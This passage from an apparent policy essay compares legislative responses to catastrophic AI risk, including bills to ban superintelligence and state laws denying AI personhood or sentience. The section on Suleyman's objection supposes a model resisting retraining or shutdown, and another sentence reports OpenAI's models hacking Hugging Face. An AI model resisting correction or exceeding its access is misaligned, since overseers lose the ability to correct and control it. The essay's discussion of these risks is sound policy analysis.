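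Some state legislators have responded with resolutions. The Ohio General Assembly's *S. C. R. No. 14*, introduced by Senator Blessing, would condemn a moratorium "in all of its iterations" and urge Congress to reject one. Its preamble blames lobbying by large AI companies and calls executive orders that try to legislate on AI unconstitutional. Pennsylvania's resolution, from seven House members, would also ask the president to stop threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. It cites the state's existing laws on deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

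These resolutions are symbolic, but they defend binding law, or at least the power to pass it. So far they are weak even as symbols, because Pennsylvania's went to a committee in March 2026 and Ohio's was still in a Senate committee in November, according to the Ohio General Assembly's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 14*.

The resolutions cannot have caused the two defeats in Congress, because both resolutions mention them as past events. An open letter from 260 state legislators in June 2025 is a more plausible cause, since it reached Congress four weeks before the Senate's vote. But 40 state attorneys general had already objected, and a group of Republican governors also objected. With that much opposition from officials of both parties, the moratorium might well have failed without the letter.

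The executive order did not itself preempt state AI laws, because a president cannot repeal a state statute. To override them, the administration needs either a court ruling against each law or an act of Congress. In September 2026 the sponsors of the three frontier AI laws still described them as enacted and were calling for further state action. Companies have to comply with these laws until a court or Congress blocks them, though the threat of lawsuits and lost funding may discourage other states from passing similar ones.

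That threat also makes a state's position easier to judge. A resolution against preemption gives the federal government nothing to challenge in court, so legislators can support one at little risk. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the executive order, when doing so could have exposed New York to a lawsuit. Even weakened, the law was stronger evidence of the state's willingness to regulate than a resolution would have been.

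## Acknowledgments of catastrophic AI risk that have not yet become law

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not stop companies from building more powerful systems. By December 2026, legislators who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, had produced letters, speeches and bills, but no law. Many of these date from September 2026 and are too recent to judge, but Britain's record goes back to 2023.

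### Bletchley and the promised British bill

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU at a summit in England in November 2023. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to study the risks together and keep meeting. The signatories were governments rather than legislatures, and Britain, the host, did not intend the declaration as a step towards a statute. A week earlier, its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

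In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election, it made a similar commitment in that July's King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws. More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill to do this, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Parliament gave ministers the power to make some AI safety rules in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it by October 2026.

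The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. This is a better explanation for the delay than the Bletchley Declaration, which cannot have satisfied the demand for a law because Labour promised one seven months later. Labour's promise was a poor guide to what the government would do, even though it was a much stronger signal than the declaration. It came from a party that was about to control Parliament, and it named the companies that would bear the duties.

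### The letter from MPs and peers

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help. Three days later, in a letter published by the campaign group ControlAI, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. The signatories included 15 former ministers and came from at least four parties, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

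Even if all 70 had been MPs, they would have made up only about 11% of the House of Commons. 64% of MPs signed the early day motion for a climate law, but ministers did not agree to that law until the opposition leader called for one, and Sobel's bill has no comparable backer.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach but that it was exploring other measures, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of the Guardian's report. The government was not obliged to give fuller reasons.

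Parliamentary committees can get a fuller answer, because by convention the government replies to their reports within about two months. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) came out three days after the letter. The committee wanted a new law covering the whole AI supply chain and an oversight body with real powers (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The government replied on 20 November and stressed the role of existing regulators. The reply amounts to another refusal for now, but it gives reasons that the committee can challenge.

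A second committee was more specific about what a law should contain. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules. Among other things, the state cannot insist on testing a model before its release, make companies report incidents or halt a dangerous deployment. The committee published its report on 18 November, so the government's reply is due in January 2027.

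### What ministers did instead

The government did move towards binding law that autumn, but through an existing bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and on 19 October ministers tabled an amendment on AI. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. A developer could come under the rules if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the more modest aim of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Much will depend on the detailed regulations, which ministers would write later after consulting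 industry.

The amendment came five weeks after the MPs' letter, but the letter probably had little influence on it. The signatories had asked for a ban on superintelligence, while the amendment concerns cybersecurity. Ministers had a more direct reason to act after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which the company confirmed in July. The bill itself was in preparation long before the letter.

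On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for G20 leaders to agree in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims as human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Asked about an AI bill, Burnham said international principles should come first and conceded that the cyber bill did not fully deal with AI. The government has no timetable for a separate law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

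A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave another reason for not legislating. He told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. If the UK and the EU are otherwise alike, EU rules added about four percentage points, which is a real effect but far smaller than being cut off.

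The Manchester Compact could have a substitution effect if ministers keep citing it as a reason to wait. It would be a convenient excuse for delay because it depends on the United States, a G20 member whose president, Donald Trump, in September rejected any international scheme for governing AI. However, ministers had put off the bill for two years before anyone proposed the compact, and wanting an international agreement is reasonable because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the delay, which is that the government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

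### The Canadian statement

ControlAI ran a similar campaign in Canada. In a 2026 statement that ControlAI published, MPs and senators compared the extinction risk from superintelligence to that of nuclear war. They asked Canada to negotiate an international ban with a "trust but verify" system, in which countries check one another's compliance. The named signatories included three Liberal MPs, four Conservatives and seven senators. One Bloc Québécois MP signed on behalf of the party's MPs, which matters more than an individual signature because it commits the party.

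The statement is still an open letter, and neither chamber has voted on it. It asks for a treaty rather than a domestic law, so even if Canada did everything the signatories want, the result would still depend on other governments. It also leaves the hardest questions to the negotiators, such as what counts as superintelligence and how inspectors would find it. Leaving these open makes it easier for members of rival parties to sign, much as broad wording helped the UN declaration on cloning.

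### Bills and statements in the US Congress

Neither chamber of Congress appears to have passed a "sense of" resolution on human extinction or loss of control over AI. The closest texts are parts of larger statutes. In 2022 Congress ordered a federal assessment of catastrophic and existential risks, including those from emerging technologies. The research organisation RAND published the assessment in 2024, with a chapter on AI. In December 2024 Congress added a "sense of Congress" clause on AI and nuclear weapons to the yearly defence law, together with a statement that AI should not weaken the principle of human control over the use of these weapons. Neither measure placed a duty on AI companies.

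In May 2026, 35 members of Congress (6.5%) signed a letter about the risks of advanced AI. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and presented it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before deploying such systems. The department would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, people who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate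 death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

If enacted, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would be fully binding, imposing legal duties and creating an agency. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. These terms would need careful definitions, because AI already exceeds people at many tasks and a court would have to decide how many it takes for a system to be covered. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that the company's newest model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.

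Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already introduced a less drastic bill in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to the Department of Energy for testing, including for the risk of losing control of them. The bill did not require a ban, but it had not become law either. Cappelletti thinks the Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass, since the Republican majority had struggled to agree even on milder rules and Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Both bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027.

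Most formal votes acknowledging catastrophic AI risk have come from legislatures that were passing binding law at the same time. The EU's AI Act covers loss of control, and the three state laws cover catastrophic risks. The main exception is California's 2018 endorsement of the Asilomar principles, which seems to have had little to do with the state's later law.

### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

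On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries, about 11% of the UN's members, in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day, the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump rejected international governance of it. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) also reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. None of this created a duty for any government or company.

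Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, show how long it can take to get from acknowledging a risk to binding law. Governments have discussed these weapons under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, where decisions require consensus. The General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on the subject in 2024, but that majority could not force the other countries to negotiate in the treaty talks. In September 2026, after 13 years of those talks, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called for negotiations on a legally binding agreement.

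On 21 November the treaty's members agreed that experts should write rules within two years, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. As with the European Parliament's request for a right to disconnect, supporters got the votes they needed by accepting a weaker text.

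The earlier resolutions probably helped keep the subject on the agenda, but the growing use of AI in war could explain both the resolutions and the new talks. The outcome at the two-year deadline will provide clearer evidence. If the experts have produced only principles by then, 15 years of near-unanimous concern will not have led to a binding rule.

### The AI institutes

Britain has no AI law, but it has built the capacity to test advanced AI. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, which it turned into the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The institute tests models before and after release. By October 2026 it had more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The latest budget added £500 million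 for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, including protecting schools and hospitals. The government has not said how much of this the institute will get.

The taskforce behind this capacity was about six months older than the Bletchley Declaration, so the capacity did not result from the declaration. The same government wanted both the taskforce and the declaration, and the release of ChatGPT a year before the summit had given it a reason to act.

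The institute has no power to compel companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the institute depends on their cooperation, which does not guarantee that they will give it access to a new model or act if it considers the model unsafe. The European Commission, by contrast, has strong legal powers but a small team to use them.

Narayan argued in the speech that laws achieve little without institutions to enforce them, and cited the four factory inspectors whom Britain appointed in 1833 because earlier laws on child labour had failed. The point is sound, but the example also counts against the government, because the act that created the inspectors also limited children's working hours and so gave them rules to enforce. The AI institute has no comparable law to enforce.

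The US institute is weaker still. The Commerce Department announced it on the first day of the Bletchley summit, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, so it cannot have been a response to the declaration either. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It has tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2026 JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Common Dreams that all American protections were voluntary and that no agency could investigate a serious AI incident. This is a fair description of the federal government, though it overlooks the state laws.

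In Britain, expert capacity has produced acknowledgments. In his warning of 30 November, Burnham quoted a letter from the institute's directors, published that day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors said they were highly uncertain, but wrote that AI might outpace human oversight on its current course. They also warned that existing safety techniques might not work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The 70 legislators had already asked Burnham to make AI a priority at the G20 and may have had some influence, but he cited the experts. Similarly, in 2008 ministers accepted a target from the UK's climate committee after resisting campaigners' demands for the same one.

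### Whether the statements build momentum

Senator Sanders argues for building momentum, saying in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026). On this view, a bill that fails can still be useful because it makes other politicians take a position and shows whether voters care. ControlAI follows the same logic in Britain and Canada, where it starts by collecting signatures and attaches a request for binding rules.

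Critics mostly argue that statements are not enough. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the speeches at the UN an inspiring "groundswell" but said that every country needed licensing, liability for AI companies and a halt to the most dangerous development. Branch complained that Congress had failed to act despite repeated warnings. Neither claims that fewer statements would have led legislators to act sooner.

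There is little sign of a substitution effect among campaigners, who asked for more after each statement. The effect is more plausible among governments, since ministers can point to summits, voluntary testing and a future compact whenever someone asks for a law. The recombinant-DNA guidelines helped prevent a statute, but the agency behind them could withdraw funding, and AISI has no comparable power over companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

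The statements of September 2026 are also poor evidence of momentum because they had a common cause, the July hacking incident, which had alarmed people in all these places. On 7 September the UN's human rights chief warned of an "existential risk", according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026). The next day a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If a law follows in 2027, these events could explain it as well as any letter.

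### Which acknowledgments have the features that should matter

| Acknowledgment | Addressee | Deadline | Draft law | Duty to reply | Known opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | None in particular | None | No | No | Little, since it cost nothing |
| British letter | Prime minister | None | Yes, Sobel's bill | No | The government |
| British committee reports | The government | About two months, for a reply | No | Yes, by convention | The government, on a new general law |
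| Canadian statement | Canada's government | None | No | No | Untested |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Congress | End of this Congress | Yes | No | Trump and many Republicans |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | November 2027 | Standards to come from AISI | No | Trump, on international schemes |
| Autonomous-weapons talks | Government experts | Two years | To be written | No | The United States and Russia, on binding rules |

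The sixth feature, organised beneficiaries, hardly distinguishes them. Everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, so the beneficiaries are a large, unorganised group of the kind Edelman thought symbols could satisfy. Campaign groups speak for them, and some employees of AI companies have endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill.

The companies' general support for oversight is weak evidence of how they would respond to a bill that might pass. Their leaders have asked for more oversight, which should weaken the usual opposition to regulation, but companies whose research leaders had endorsed the Asilomar principles later opposed California's first frontier AI bill. A ban on superintelligence would cost them far more than that bill.

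Judged by these features, the British committee reports have better prospects than the letters, because the government has to answer them and the later report names the missing powers. The autonomous-weapons talks have a deadline and people assigned to write a text, but they require consensus, so a single government can block it. The British cyber amendment is closer to becoming binding law than any of the proposals in the table, because it is part of a government bill and ministers can pass it without anyone in Parliament having to agree that AI might cause a catastrophe.

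## Acknowledgment and denial of AI welfare in legislation

No legislature appears to have formally acknowledged that AI systems may have interests of their own. The European Parliament suggested the status of "electronic persons" in 2017 as a way to compensate people injured by robots, and the UK's sentience act covers only animals. In the United States, four states have passed laws denying that AI can be a legal person, and legislators in other states have proposed declaring that it cannot feel.

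*Legal personhood* is the ability to hold rights and duties. People have it, and so do companies, which feel nothing. *Consciousness* means having experiences of any kind, and *sentience* means being able to have good or bad ones, such as pleasure or pain. Pigs can suffer but are not legal persons. A law about personhood therefore does not settle whether AI can suffer.

### State laws on personhood and sentience

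According to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states had introduced bills of this kind between 2022 and September 2026. These include the four that became law:

| State | What the text denies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Personhood | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Personhood | Law since April 2026 |
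| Oklahoma | Personhood | Passed the House in March 2026, not law by September |
| Ohio | Personhood and sentience | In a House committee in April 2026, not law by September |
| Missouri | Personhood and sentience | Not law by September 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Personhood and sentience | Not law by September 2026 |
| Kentucky | Personhood | Proposed in September 2026 |

The earliest laws had little to do with AI. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to AI along with "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, wanted to stop campaigners from using legal rights to protect nature, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. The bill became law on 31 March 2022 (BillTrack50, 2022), eight months before ChatGPT's release.

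Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) reports that fear of digital systems replacing human government motivated North Dakota's bill. One version of the bill would have denied AI "any right personhood entails". The final law, North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, only excludes AI from the definition of "person".

Tennessee's sponsors had AI itself in mind. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. The bill would also have stated that machines are not "life", but the enacted version covers only the word "person", according to FastDemocracy's summary (2025). The House approved the bill by 93 votes to 2.

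The bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin go further. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes under state law. Missouri's *HB 1746* would do the same, and would bar anyone from treating an AI system as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". Both bills would prevent AI systems from marrying. The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, relies on the religious doctrine that only humans bear God's image, and told reporters that AI would "forever and always be non-sentient".

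Other sponsors mainly want to keep people responsible for what their machines do. Cody Maynard, who wrote Oklahoma's bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Kentucky's proposal, from Democrat Adrielle Camuel, would confirm that nobody can use AI to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

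### What the laws rule out

A state can deny AI personhood and still protect AI systems. Idaho's law denies personhood to AI and animals in the same sentence, yet cruelty to animals is still a crime there. A declaration that AI is nonsentient would be a bigger obstacle, because a state agency could hardly assess whether a system suffers if the law defines it as unable to suffer. A later legislature could still repeal the declaration.

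None of these texts appears to forbid research on AI consciousness or stop a company from protecting its own models. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the campaigner Tony Rost still worries about the signal they send. He points to a 1996 rule that barred the US Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. The rule did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. The comparison is loose, as Rost partly concedes, because the rule restricted an agency's budget and the AI bills do not.

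The four laws have little immediate effect because AI had no legal rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, they mainly stop judges from recognising AI as a person. Although they are statutes, in practice they work much like symbolic declarations because they bind courts and public bodies rather than AI companies. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it intrudes on the courts' powers. The case was pending in June 2026.

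The large majorities are weak evidence of considered opinion. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a study of all these bills, found almost no organised opposition and little input from experts. Many of the bills share nearly identical wording, and copied text is not evidence about whether AI can suffer. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all had bills with the same list of 11 excluded categories and definitions copied from Utah. Washington's bill listed AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

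The concern about liability is more practical, but a personhood ban only partly addresses it. The ban stops a company from arguing that its chatbot is the legally responsible party, but doesn't settle which humans or companies are responsible. A New Jersey bill introduced in October 2026 addresses that question by classing chatbots as consumer products, without ruling on whether they can feel. Providers could be liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

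A personhood ban could therefore substitute for liability law if legislators believe it has solved the problem. There is no evidence yet that this has happened. Researchers could check whether the four states with bans are slower than similar states to pass laws like New Jersey's.

### Arguments about personhood

Some scholars think a limited form of personhood would make advanced AI safer. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them accountable. A system with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, and might obey the law to avoid losing these resources. The argument does not require AI to be conscious, since fines influence companies, which are not conscious. But fines influence companies through the people who run them, and nobody has shown that fines would influence AI.

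Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for frontier AI would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They think today's artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how the networks are built. They add that even a conscious system would not have the right kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the way frontier systems work in swarms makes this problem worse. Copying is also a problem for political rights, because if each copy of a model had a vote, a company could create as many voters as it could afford to run.

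These are good reasons not to give AI human rights, but they do not show that its treatment is unimportant. AI Frontiers suggests narrower bans, such as on AI voting or human-AI marriage. These would prevent the outcomes that worry sponsors most without deciding whether AI welfare matters.

### What a legislature could ask for

The best-known proposals come from Long, Sebo and colleagues. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have morally significant agency in the near future. It asks AI companies to acknowledge that the issue is important and difficult, assess their systems for evidence of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with an appropriate level of concern. It does not claim that existing systems are conscious.

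A legislature could adapt each of these steps. The easiest would be a resolution that asks a scientific body to report on the evidence by a certain date. AI Frontiers proposes that a federal or state committee start studying the question now. Birch has proposed standing sentience committees, which would consider, without waiting for proof, any entity that might realistically be sentient. Britain already has such a committee for animals, but ministers would need a new act to extend its work to AI.

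Rost suggests two additions for states that still want to deny personhood. The law could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or it could require legislators to review it if a body such as the US National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Both would keep today's rule in place, so a sponsor concerned mainly about liability would lose nothing by agreeing.

A duty to assess AI systems for consciousness would be the first step that binds companies, but it would be hard to write because scientists disagree about what to look for. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) reviews the research. Butlin and colleagues compared AI designs with six scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate under any of them, though they thought future systems might qualify. Goldstein and Schwitzgebel argued that existing language agents may already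 meet the conditions of one of these theories, which links consciousness to a "workspace" that shares information across the whole system. A workable law might therefore require developers to publish how each system fares under several theories, instead of a yes-or-no answer on whether it is conscious.

The strictest proposals would limit what developers may build. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on creating artificial consciousness, because a mistake could cause vast suffering. Less drastic limits could cover training methods designed to produce signs of distress. Any such limit would need a test for distress, and theories of consciousness disagree about what that test should be.

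Governments are poorly prepared for the possibility of sentient AI. Rost's index gives 31 jurisdictions an average preparedness score of 33 out of 100, with Britain highest at 49. The scores are rough because language models produced them before people reviewed them, and the Netherlands' score ranged from 30 to 50 in different runs. About 45% of Britain's score comes from its research environment and the general flexibility of its institutions, rather than from work on AI sentience. The United States came third with 45, but the index covers only national governments, so state laws against AI personhood did not lower its score.

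### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). His reason is that models will become very hard to control if developers tell them during training that their welfare matters.

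Some AI welfare measures face a serious safety objection. A model trained to value its own interests might resist people who want to retrain it or shut it down. A law that restricted retraining or deletion would also take away tools developers need when a model turns out to be unsafe.

The objection is much weaker against a study, an advisory committee or a duty to assess, since none of these requires developers to tell a model anything. Ignoring welfare also has risks. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that refusing to recognise a conscious AI's moral status could lead to conflict with it. If Salib and Goldstein are right, a system with goals of its own may cooperate more readily when it has something to lose. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so a cautious legislature would exempt safety testing, retraining and shutdown from any early protections.

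### Anthropic's rule against cruelty

The clearest acknowledgment of AI welfare so far is a company policy. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced that from 12 November it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. It does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or testing. The announcement drew a backlash, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a debate over whether anyone should treat software like a person.

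Later legislators could use the rule as a draft. Its word "needless" serves the same purpose as "unnecessary" in the British law against causing animals unnecessary suffering, and its exceptions show where a company thinks the boundary lies. A state law declaring AI nonsentient would probably not affect the rule, because a company can set terms for its customers without proving that its product has feelings.

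A voluntary rule on AI welfare is less likely to replace a law, at least for now, because it can only satisfy demand that already exists and no legislature seems close to passing such a law. The recombinant-DNA guidelines could delay a statute only because Congress was already considering one. Voluntary rules on AI welfare could start to displace legislation if a bill were introduced and companies cited their own policies as a reason not to pass it, much as websites did with privacy in the 1990s.

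The rule would also be a poor substitute because it restricts users, not Anthropic. If models can suffer, most of what matters to them probably happens when their developer trains, tests or retires them. Some critics say that companies raise the possibility of AI consciousness to deflect oversight. The rule gives Anthropic no obvious way to avoid liability, but that criticism would apply to a company that claimed its model was responsible for its own actions.

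### Public opinion

Surveys suggest that many people would protect AI if they believed it could feel. In a nationally representative US survey by Anthis and colleagues, one in five adults thought some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers. Both groups supported welfare protections for AI that might be sentient and favoured introducing safeguards early. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034 were between 25% and 30%.

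Those interviews took place in 2023 and 2024, so they may not reflect what people think after two more years of using AI. The wording also matters, because someone who believes AI will never be sentient can support rights for *sentient* AI and still vote for Ohio's bill. An older survey, *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, found political differences in how much legal protection people wanted for such systems. The state bills could widen those differences if the parties take opposite sides.

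Probability estimates do not settle the matter either. In the index, Rost calls 25–30% "not negligible", but the essay in The Regulatory Review cites the researchers' estimate and says such numbers do not require precautionary governance. Both positions are defensible, because a one-in-four chance may justify paying for a study but not halting an industry.

### The comparison with animals

Like animals, AI systems cannot vote, so any law for their benefit depends on people willing to act for them. Animals have had such advocates for much longer. Britain had a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the RSPCA followed two years later. *Digital minds in 2025* describes the first large-scale call for research funding on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status, which a group of funders issued only that year. Even the case against Utah's law, in which AI is only one of many excluded categories,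 came from an animal-rights group.

Scientists also have better evidence about animals than about AI systems. Birch's team could check whether an injured crab tends its wounds, but a language model has no body to injure. It has learned from so much human writing about pain that it can describe suffering convincingly whether or not it feels any. Developers can also train it to claim or deny having feelings. For these reasons, Butlin and colleagues examined how systems are built instead of how they behave.

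Even with these advantages, high-minded language about animal sentience usually comes with little direct or immediate change, according to *Does sentience legislation help animals*. Older cruelty laws have often protected animals more directly, and AI has no equivalent laws. Acknowledging AI welfare would therefore probably achieve less than the animal provisions did, unless the law also set up a committee or required developers to assess their systems.

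AI welfare may be easier to regulate than farm animal welfare in one respect, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, while ending cages in the EU means persuading thousands of farmers to rebuild. These companies have far more money for lobbying than most farmers, but a rule against something they do not yet do would cost them little. As with octopus farming, legislators could ban the deliberate building of AI that can suffer before anyone does it. Such a ban might attract support even from people who reject AI rights. Hoel and Aguirre, for instance, include non-conscious AI among their recommendations.
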